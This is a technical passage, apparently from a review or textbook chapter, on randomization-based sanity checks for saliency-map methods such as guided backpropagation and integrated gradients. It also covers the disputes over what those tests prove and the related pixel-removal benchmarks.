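Nie and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones to find out what produces the images. In the same year, Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of replacement a general test for saliency-map methods, measuring the changes as well as judging them by eye. They applied it to eight methods and added another test, in which a network trains on shuffled labels. An error in their code exaggerated the result for guided backpropagation, but Sixt and colleagues repeated the test and confirmed that the method's maps do not depend on the later layers.

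### What a failed test means

A network's weights hold what it has learned from its training data. Replacing them with random numbers destroys the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains the trained network should change too. For a network that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights always give a new map. If a method returns the same map for the trained network and the randomized one, the map can't help debug the weights, because it would look the same with or without a fault in them.

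A map that does not depend on the weights may still depend on the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

Passing the test proves little, since fresh noise would also pass, as it would in the comparisons between classes. A conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper similarly said that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones. Later papers dispute how much a failure proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounded some of the results, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn against using randomization as the main criterion for discarding a method.

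### Running the weight test

The main version is cascading randomization, which works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no trained weights remain.
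4. Compare each of these maps with the one from the trained network.

In the other version, the tester randomizes one layer, computes the map, and restores the trained weights before moving to another layer. This isolates the effect of each layer, whereas every step of the cascade after the first also includes the effect of randomizing the layers above.

Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomized the network in 17 blocks, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and ending with the first convolutional layer. Most of the blocks contain several sets of filters of different sizes. Within each block, they replaced the filter weights, the biases and the variables used in batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's responses. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results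 with a uniform distribution.

They also trained two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). One is a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, which have 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and are each followed by max-pooling. After these come a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons and the ten class scores. The other network has only fully connected layers, with 2,500, 1,500 and 10 neurons. The convolutional network classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly, and the fully connected network 98.7%.

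Adebayo and colleagues published code that they describe as mostly illustrative. It includes scripts for training the small networks and notebooks for both versions of the test. The notebook for cascading randomization on Inception v3 uses one photograph of a bird and also computes the similarity measures.

### Measuring how much a map changed

Before comparing two maps, Adebayo and colleagues scaled the maps' values to lie between −1 and 1. They then used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in the two maps. One version uses the signed values, so a pixel that counts for the class and a pixel that counts against it fall at opposite ends of the order. The other uses absolute values, so it ranks pixels only by how strongly the map marks them.

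The remaining measures compare visible structure, and Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet, since digits and clothing on blank backgrounds are unlike natural images. One is SSIM, which they computed in windows five pixels wide. For the same window in maps $a$ and $b$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)},$$

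where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final value is the average over all windows. The other measure uses a histogram of gradients. Here "gradient" means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the derivative of a class score. The histogram records which directions the lines run in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, and the measure is the correlation between the histograms of the two maps.

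To check that unrelated images don't also get high values, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Each of the four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

But noise is an easy case because it varies strongly inside every window. If two maps are nearly flat inside a window, their variances and covariance are close to zero, and the right-hand factors of the SSIM formula give a ratio close to $C_2/C_2 = 1$, whatever patterns the maps form on a larger scale. Where both maps are blank, SSIM is exactly 1. Smooth maps and maps with large empty areas therefore get high SSIM values even if the network has changed completely.

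This probably explains why Grad-CAM's SSIM curve on Inception v3 stayed at the top, together with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even though Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes the test. Grad-CAM's heat map for Inception v3 has only 8 by 8 positions. When the map is stretched over a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, each position is about 37 pixels wide, so the map barely changes within five pixels. SSIM alone would not have separated a method that passes from one that fails.

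### Which maps changed

Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported "no change regardless of model degradation" for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM in any network or data set. Randomizing one layer at a time gave matching results.

They also trained Inception v4, a relative of Inception v3, to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. For one X-ray, they printed the trained network's guided backpropagation map beside the map from a network with completely random weights, and described the two as virtually indistinguishable. A doctor who saw only the random network's map would have no reason to distrust it.

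Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value. The other is integrated gradients, which starts from a baseline image, usually black, and moves in small steps to the photograph. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha,$$

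where $x$ is the photograph, $\bar{x}$ the baseline, $S$ the class score, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. For a linear network with weights $w$ and a black baseline, the gradient is $w$ at every step, so the result is simply $x \odot w$. (The published calculation has an extra factor of ½, which is a slip but affects only the scale.)

With both methods, a viewer could still make out the bird after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The maps also remained very similar to the original as measured by SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still showed the bird's outline but no longer showed which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

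Four pixels are enough to reproduce this. Suppose that the gradient is +1 or −1 at each pixel, and that randomizing the network reverses the sign at two of them:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Map from the trained network | 10 | −8 | 2 | −1 |
| Map from the random network | 10 | 8 | −2 | −1 |

The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values and 0.2 for the signed values. The two maps look identical when displayed as brightness without sign.

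### When the photograph outweighs the gradient

In a real network, the gradient changes in size as well as sign. Adebayo and colleagues therefore multiplied ImageNet photographs by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients, and compared the products. The photograph dominated the products, and they concluded that methods that multiply the input by the gradient could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

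How strongly it dominates depends on the image. Say that a share $z$ of the pixels is exactly zero. These pixels remain zero whatever one multiplies them by, so they are at the bottom of the order in both products. Even if the order of the other pixels is completely unrelated, the rank correlation of the absolute values is

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

About four fifths of a typical MNIST image is blank, and $z = 0.8$ gives 0.98. Almost perfect agreement on a digit may therefore show only that both maps are blank in the background. A photograph with brightness spread evenly from black to white has hardly any exact zeros. If its multipliers are Gaussian, the logarithms of the two products' absolute values have a correlation of only about 0.45.

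A reviewer raised this concern about Adebayo and colleagues' draft, which drew its evidence from MNIST. The reviewer thought the real problem was the special role these methods give to zero. Zero means "no ink" in a drawing of a digit, but in a photograph black is as meaningful as grey or white. The ImageNet experiment in the published version answers part of the objection. The calculation suggests that the effect is real for photographs but much weaker than for digits.

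These maps are explicitly multiplied by the photograph, whereas in guided backpropagation the photograph affects the result only through information recorded during the forward pass. The same visible outline can therefore survive randomization for different reasons, and the test alone doesn't show which one applies.

### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an extreme case because it has never learned anything. For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned labels to the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could only do this by memorizing the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They computed maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. They used the small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, not ImageNet.

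The reasoning is similar to that of the weight test. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained with the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Maps from integrated gradients and from multiplying the gradient by the input changed mainly in their signs, and the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these for maps from a properly trained network.

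Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, although with shuffled labels, the map for a handwritten zero still looked plausible because it gave positive values to most of the digit. The change doesn't support the broad statement in the paper's abstract that some methods are independent of both the model and the data-generating process, at least for guided backpropagation. One would expect a visible change from a method that depends on the early layers, because a network that memorizes images may learn different early filters.

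One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper doubted the logic of the label test because the features that help a network memorize an image might also help classify it, so a good map could legitimately stay the same. The reviewer still expected to see some difference. Maps can also change for reasons other than the labels, since two networks that learn the true labels from different random starting weights can end up with different maps. Comparing two such networks would show how much of the change comes from the labels, but Adebayo and colleagues only compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

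### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no training and no network, and showed the results for photographs of a junco (a small bird), an ear of corn and a terrier. Guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had barely changed under randomization, were the closest to the edge detector by SSIM. They then erased everything but the edges from a photograph and gave the result to the network. The guided backpropagation map looked much like the one for the full photograph.

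"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns of confirmation bias in judging these images by eye. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "junco", so a viewer who knows the label will readily accept it as an explanation, even if the tool that produced it used no learned information about birds.

In the single-filter network from the previous section, the derivative at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel fired. There are $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of firing and non-firing ReLUs, so away from the border the map has at most 512 different values, no matter how large the photograph is.

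A strip of pixels with the three-weight filter (−1, 3, −1) shows how the edge appears. The strip has brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and continues in both directions:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU fires | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Derivative | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

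The derivative is 1 in both flat regions, although one is five times as bright as the other, and it differs from 1 only around the edge. Raising the bright side from 5 to 10 leaves the bottom row unchanged. If the bright side is less than twice as bright as the dark side, every ReLU is active and the edge disappears from the map. Another filter would have a different threshold and give different numbers, but it could still mark the same edge.

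In this network, the gradient and guided backpropagation give the same map. The output is a plain sum, so the signal reaching each ReLU is 1 and the backward ReLU deletes nothing. The derivation therefore shows how an untrained convolution can highlight edges, but it can't explain why the two methods behave so differently in deep networks. That difference comes from guided backpropagation deleting negative signals at many layers.

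The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper were cautious about comparing the maps to the output of an edge detector. One observed that a network with one convolutional layer is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so edges in its map might be a correct explanation. Another said that neural networks generally process edges and shapes, and asked for a measurement of whether the maps favour important edges over unimportant ones. A map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is therefore a reason for suspicion, but its failure to change when the weights change is stronger evidence that it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

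### The error in the guided backpropagation code

When Sixt and colleagues repeated cascading randomization in 2020, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized.

Identical maps should have been a warning sign, because the last step of the backward pass places copies of the first-layer filters on the image, so new filters change the pixels even if the signal from the layers above stays the same. The claim of no change also covered the small fully connected network, where the theory of random weights predicts a visible change. That network has 784 input pixels and 2,500 neurons in its first layer, so the image part of the picture should be about 0.6 times the noise, according to the earlier estimate for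 one random layer.

Two years earlier, a reviewer of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues had come close to finding the problem. The reviewer asked whether their guided backpropagation was correct, because they described it as setting activations to zero instead of gradients. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heat map, so one example should have been blank in the top left corner, where the heat map was zero, but it wasn't.

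The published version describes the guided backpropagation rule correctly, but its result for Guided Grad-CAM is still hard to believe. Adebayo and colleagues report that the Grad-CAM map changes with the weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation image, so if the map changes and the image stays fixed, the product has to change wherever the image is not zero.

Adebayo and colleagues have since posted a correction with their code and updated the preprint. They withdraw the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant, but maintain that it is invariant to the weights of the higher layers. The original wording remains in the 2018 proceedings.

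| Weights replaced | Guided backpropagation in the 2018 conference paper | In the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers only | No change | No change |
| Early layers too | No change | The map becomes distorted |
| All layers | Same map as from the trained network | The map still looks much like the input image |

The comparison changes in the bottom row. Adebayo and colleagues originally compared the random network's map with the trained network's, but the correction compares it with the photograph. Both maps can resemble the photograph and still differ from each other, as Nie and colleagues found for VGG-16. The corrected statement agrees with Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation restores the input, which the original statement did not quite fit.

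The bug also explains most of the disagreement with Nie and colleagues over the effect of randomizing only the first layer, so there is now little need to attribute it to the choice of similarity measure.

In the correction, Adebayo and colleagues say that their findings remain unchanged overall. This is fair for the practical warning, since a map that doesn't depend on the later layers can't reveal a fault in them, and those layers determine which class the network predicts. It isn't fair for the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, which was false. The correction also doesn't discuss Guided Grad-CAM or the X-ray example. If the X-ray maps came from the same code, the bug would have affected them too, because complete randomization includes the early layers.

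### Repeating the test on more methods

Sixt and colleagues ran cascading randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They used SSIM to compare each map with the one from the trained network, and computed 99% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the photographs. They tested more of the methods that change the gradient's backward rule than Adebayo and colleagues, who had not tested deconvnet.

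Some forms of relevance propagation start from the class score, and randomizing the output layer can turn a positive score into a negative one. Every value in the map then changes sign while the pattern stays the same. An ordinary comparison would show a large change, and the method would pass the test. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the inverted map with the original and kept the higher of the two similarities.

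The methods fell into two groups. In one, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. This group contained guided backpropagation, deconvnet, Deep Taylor decomposition, several forms of relevance propagation and RectGrad. It also contained PatternAttribution, which adjusts the weights to allow for noise in each layer's input, and Excitation Backprop, which uses the same rule as one form of relevance propagation. The images from the other methods, including DeepLIFT, changed when the weights were randomized. The methods split the same way on ResNet-50.

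SSIM scores smooth and empty maps too highly, so it may exaggerate the gap between the groups. But Sixt and colleagues also printed the maps, and those from guided backpropagation look identical before and after VGG-16's output layer is randomized. Their test with random signals, which became nearly parallel as they passed down through the network, had already suggested the same division without using SSIM.

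A map can also change only superficially. Sixt and colleagues tested a version of relevance propagation that uses one rule in the dense layers and another in the convolutional layers. The rule for the dense layers amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it keeps negative values and depends on the weights. On VGG-16, the maps from this combination changed under randomization, but the dense layers only made some regions of the picture brighter and others darker. The lines within each region stayed the same.

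ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and the layer below it averages each feature map over all positions, so the backward pass sends the same signal to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, where a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix signals from across the image. In ResNet-50, the combination couldn't even change the brightness region by region, and the signals converged as they had with the simpler rules.

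## Disputes over what the randomization tests prove

Several groups have argued that the weight-randomization test proves less than Adebayo and colleagues claimed in 2018. They object to how it scores maps, to the images it uses, and to the assumption that randomizing a network from the top must change a good map a lot. They are largely right that the test can't rank the methods that pass it. But none of the objections shows that guided backpropagation explains why a network chose one class over another, and some of the experiments give new reasons to doubt that it does.

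### Signs, blank pixels and scaling

The dispute over scoring began with a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that networks with random weights give explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that the similarity came from the scoring. They examined only integrated gradients, a method they had helped develop, on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST.

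Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values and then computed the rank correlation over all pixels, including the blank background of each digit. With a black baseline, the maps are always zero there, and these shared zeros alone push the correlation close to 1. Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but counted only the pixels that were not black. The correlation then dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. When they used signed values instead, it eventually fell to 0, even with the black pixels included.

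The value of 0.4 comes from the multiplication by the image, not from a remaining similarity. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images of digits by random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products. For this method and this measure, a correlation of about 0.4 therefore means that nothing from the trained network is left.

Adebayo and colleagues later added a note to the workshop paper saying that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaces it and addresses these concerns. In the longer paper, they report signed and absolute correlations separately, and so concede much of the point about integrated gradients.

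Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer onward, and their SSIM was about half that of the maps with it. They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify sentences as positive or negative. With BERT, both versions changed when they randomized the weights. Text has no outlines for the multiplication to carry over, and each word's score is a sum in which positive and negative values tend to cancel.

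These results support the case for integrated gradients but not for guided backpropagation, which never multiplies its map by the image. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say that guided backpropagation fails the test for different reasons, and cite the analysis by Sixt and colleagues.

Scaling can also change a score. Adebayo and colleagues stretched each map to the range from −1 to 1, so one extreme pixel can set the scale for all the others. Suppose two unrelated maps have means near zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 within a window. With the usual constants, their SSIM in that window is about 0.02. If an extreme pixel elsewhere in each map shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, SSIM rises to about 0.95, although the maps are still unrelated. Binder and colleagues avoid this by dividing each map by the root mean square of its values, which a single pixel affects much less. Guided backpropagation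 still did poorly in their randomization test, so scaling doesn't explain its failure either.

### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the tests. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A network with random weights may still respond to the digit and hardly at all to the background, so a correct map of that network could mark the digit, as would a correct map of the trained network. The two maps would then match even though both were correct.

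In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images one uses to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps within each task and average over the tasks from which an image $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for a network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test uses only the natural task for each image dataset. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks for which they know where a correct map should be bright.

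One of these tasks uses MNIST digits, 50% of them with the lower half removed, and the network must classify each digit as complete or incomplete. The intact digits could also be inputs for ordinary digit recognition. For these digits, the guided backpropagation map from the network trained on this task differed clearly from the random network's map.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

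They then put pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group, and its photograph's position varied at random. A ResNet-18 that they adapted to this task reached about 77% accuracy. For an espresso next to a baboon, its guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while maps from a random ResNet-18 and from one trained only on ordinary ImageNet marked both. The gradient map passed all these tests too, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the randomization test to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

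The experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. Single-object photographs had hidden this dependence, because a network that has learned to find the object and one that responds to anything conspicuous both produce maps of the same region. But Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, which could differ in their early and middle layers as well as their late ones. The network used for the photograph pairs never had to recognize a baboon, so its filters could learn to ignore baboons, and the ReLU masks would then block the backward signal to that half of the image for every class.

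A test of class sensitivity would have to keep the network fixed, use an image containing two objects the network can recognize, and produce a map for each. Selvaraju and colleagues had done this in 2016, and viewers could not tell which object each guided backpropagation map was for. Yona and Greenfeld drew maps only for the predicted or correct label, and compared them by eye on a few examples.

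The result can depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three networks that locate and label objects, using 15 detections in everyday photographs. They scored how much the maps visibly changed under randomization, out of 7. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same networks.

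Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the network matters more than the method. They also give a simpler explanation for guided backpropagation's best score, which was on EfficientDet-D0. That network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nowhere to apply the backward ReLU and computes the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern in the maps kept SSIM high even after they randomized all the weights.

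### How much should a faithful map change?

Binder and colleagues question the randomization itself. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers keep their trained weights and respond to the same parts of the photograph as before. If a pixel doesn't affect these layers, it can't affect the layers above them, whether those have trained or random weights, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel blank in both cases.

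They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomizing the rest with five sets of weights. Relevance propagation maps still marked a hat and the outline of a fish and left out grass and the surface of a lake.

They also prove a theorem about strong activations. Let one group of $n_L$ neurons have activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group of $n_S$ neurons, and connect both groups to a neuron above with random Gaussian weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

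$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, the bound is about 6%. The same strongly active regions will therefore usually still dominate the output after the weights are randomized, and a faithful map should keep marking them. The guarantee weakens as weak neurons become more numerous, and with 25 of them for every strong one, the bound rises to 25%. The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples for whole networks.

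Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, can preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed was correct. This reasoning doesn't apply to cascading randomization, which begins with the layer that computes the class scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that randomizing this layer alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

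The argument about strong activations explains why a map may stay bright and blank in the same places, but not why the pattern inside the bright region should stay the same. Suppose two strongly active neurons have activations of 10 and 8, and weights of 1 and 0.5 to a class score, so they contribute 10 and 4. If randomization changes the weights to −0.5 and 1, they contribute −5 and 8. Both still matter more than a neuron with an activation of 0.1, but the first now counts against the class. A faithful map has to show this change, which is partly why Binder and colleagues recommend comparing signed values. Guided backpropagation can't show it because the backward ReLU deletes the negative signal.

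Zheng and colleagues dispute that strong activations keep the maps stable. They cite the experiment on a trained VGG-16 in which the largest and smallest activations of a high layer led to the same picture.

This result removes a possible defence of guided backpropagation, that its map stays the same because the same strong activations still drive the output. If that were the reason, a signal that starts from neurons with almost no influence on the output should produce a different map, and it doesn't. The result is consistent with the theorem, which is about the forward pass after randomization, because Zheng and colleagues randomized nothing here.

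### The conflict with pixel-removal tests

Binder and colleagues began with a contradiction between the randomization test and pixel-removal tests, which erase the parts of a photograph that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's confidence falls. For their pixel-removal test, they replaced up to 30 small squares per photograph with patches from a blurred copy, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, including ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, although guided backpropagation had ranked below all three in the randomization test.

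The two results are compatible if guided backpropagation finds the object but not the evidence for a particular class. Zheng and colleagues point out that its maps give high values to pixels that feed many active neurons, so erasing those pixels disrupts the decision. The maps can therefore do well in a removal test even if they look the same for every class. The test supports guided backpropagation for finding influential regions, which fits its success at locating objects in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation experiment, but it doesn't test whether a map is specific to a class.

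Erasing pixels also creates images unlike any the network saw in training, which may itself cause the loss of accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%.

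Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining. They rank the pixels of every training and test image by a method's map and replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour. They then train five networks from scratch on these images and average their accuracy. A good map should rank the most useful pixels highest, so lower accuracy after replacing them indicates a better map. The table shows their ImageNet results in per cent.

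| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |

Removing the 90% of pixels that guided backpropagation ranked highest from the photographs still left accuracy at 70.38%. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy by almost seven points more. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. When guided backpropagation determined which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone.

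Hooker and colleagues write that all three basic methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random at every level of removal. But their own results show an exception. With 10% removed, the lowest level, guided backpropagation beat both the random ranking and the gradient on ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes), although its lead over random on ImageNet was only 0.36 points. This agrees with Binder and colleagues, whose 30 squares covered at most about 13% of a standard 224 by 224 pixel photograph. The pixels that guided backpropagation ranks highest do matter, but its ranking is poor further down.

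Signed values are probably part of the problem. An edge in a guided backpropagation picture is often a positive line beside a negative one, like the (3, −3) in the strip from the first section. Ranking pixels by signed value puts the positive line at the top and the negative line at the bottom. The last 10% of pixels would then include the negative sides of many edges, which may be enough to recognize the object.

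Squaring the values before ranking puts both sides near the top. With 90% of the pixels removed, this improved guided backpropagation's result by 8.43%, and the squared versions of all three basic methods slightly beat the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues also added noise to each photograph 15 times, squared the resulting maps and averaged them. When they used guided backpropagation to make the maps, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 15.53%. So "worse than random" fairly describes the signed ranking, but not all the information in the map. Discarding signs makes guided backpropagation look better here, although it made integrated gradients look worse in the randomization test.

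Retraining has a drawback too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, removing exactly the outline of a bird leaves a gap in the shape of a bird. The Birdsnap results suggest that this happens. When Hooker and colleagues used guided backpropagation to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy rose from 55.47% with 50% of pixels removed to 59.76% with 90% removed. The remaining pixels were a subset of the earlier ones, so the improvement can't come from their colours. Either the shape of the gaps helped, or the sparser images were easier to learn from. Both possibilities make ROAR unreliable for methods that draw sharp outlines.

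### Noise and the repaired tests

Binder and colleagues also show that SSIM rewards noise. If two maps have zero covariance in a window, SSIM there is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2},$$

which is close to zero when the maps vary strongly. This is why fresh noise passes the randomization test. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

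*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs, which the 2024 paper examines in more detail. The smooth version adds noise to the photograph 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, which cancels much of their noise. It also randomizes from the input upward, which disrupts the strong activations immediately.

Smoothing raised the SSIM of the gradient methods considerably but barely affected guided backpropagation. Even so, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

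Changing the order of randomization had a larger effect. Guided backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected by randomization from the top, but its maps changed much more when Hedström and colleagues started at the bottom. This was to be expected, since earlier experiments had shown that the early layers determine much of the map. The result doesn't show whether the later layers matter, because the maps have already changed by the time the randomization reaches them.

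The efficient version drops similarity measures altogether. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low if most values fall into a few bins and high if they are spread out. With $e$ for the map from the trained network and $\hat{e}$ for the map from the completely random one, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map of that output should be too. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above both the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Hedström and colleagues present this as evidence against the original ranking.

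A good score on the efficient randomization test is weak evidence that guided backpropagation explains a class. The test measures entropy, which ignores where the values are, so a map that changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1) scores zero although the two versions mark opposite ends of the image. Guided backpropagation could also score well simply because a random network restores background that a trained one leaves out, which fills a mostly empty map with new values. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of relevance propagation scored lower on the test than purely random maps.

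Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, using a score that is higher when a test stays stable under small disturbances and reacts to large ones, with 1 being perfect. Averaged over their 16 combinations of data, network and methods, the efficient version scores 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61. The two revised versions are slightly more reliable than the original, but all three are still far from reliable enough to rank methods with similar results.

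### Passing and failing

Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes the yes-or-no form of the test, because every map changed to some extent. Guided backpropagation passes in this sense, as it does in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments. It fails when only the later layers are randomized. These results are compatible because a map can depend on the weights as a whole without depending on the ones that separate the classes. To explain a class decision, a map must depend on the later weights.

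Binder and colleagues agree that changing the weights should change the explanation. They object only to using the degree of change to compare methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls the checks necessary but notes that a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. It also credits Adebayo and colleagues with showing that deconvolution fails, but they did not test deconvnet, and the result comes from Sixt and colleagues. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also calls the test necessary, but it repeats the original finding that guided backpropagation maps stay similar even when randomization reaches the lowest layers. The correction limits that finding to the higher layers.

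Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges the criticism by Binder and colleagues and keeps the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Playing the Network Backward* cites the same criticism as its reason for leaving out SSIM, and reports the rank correlation of absolute values and the histogram measure instead. Switching measures doesn't avoid the problem, because any measure that ignores signs can stay high if strong activations keep the same regions bright after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly had found a rank correlation of 0.424 between maps that shared only the image.

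## What the images had been taken to show about a hierarchy of features

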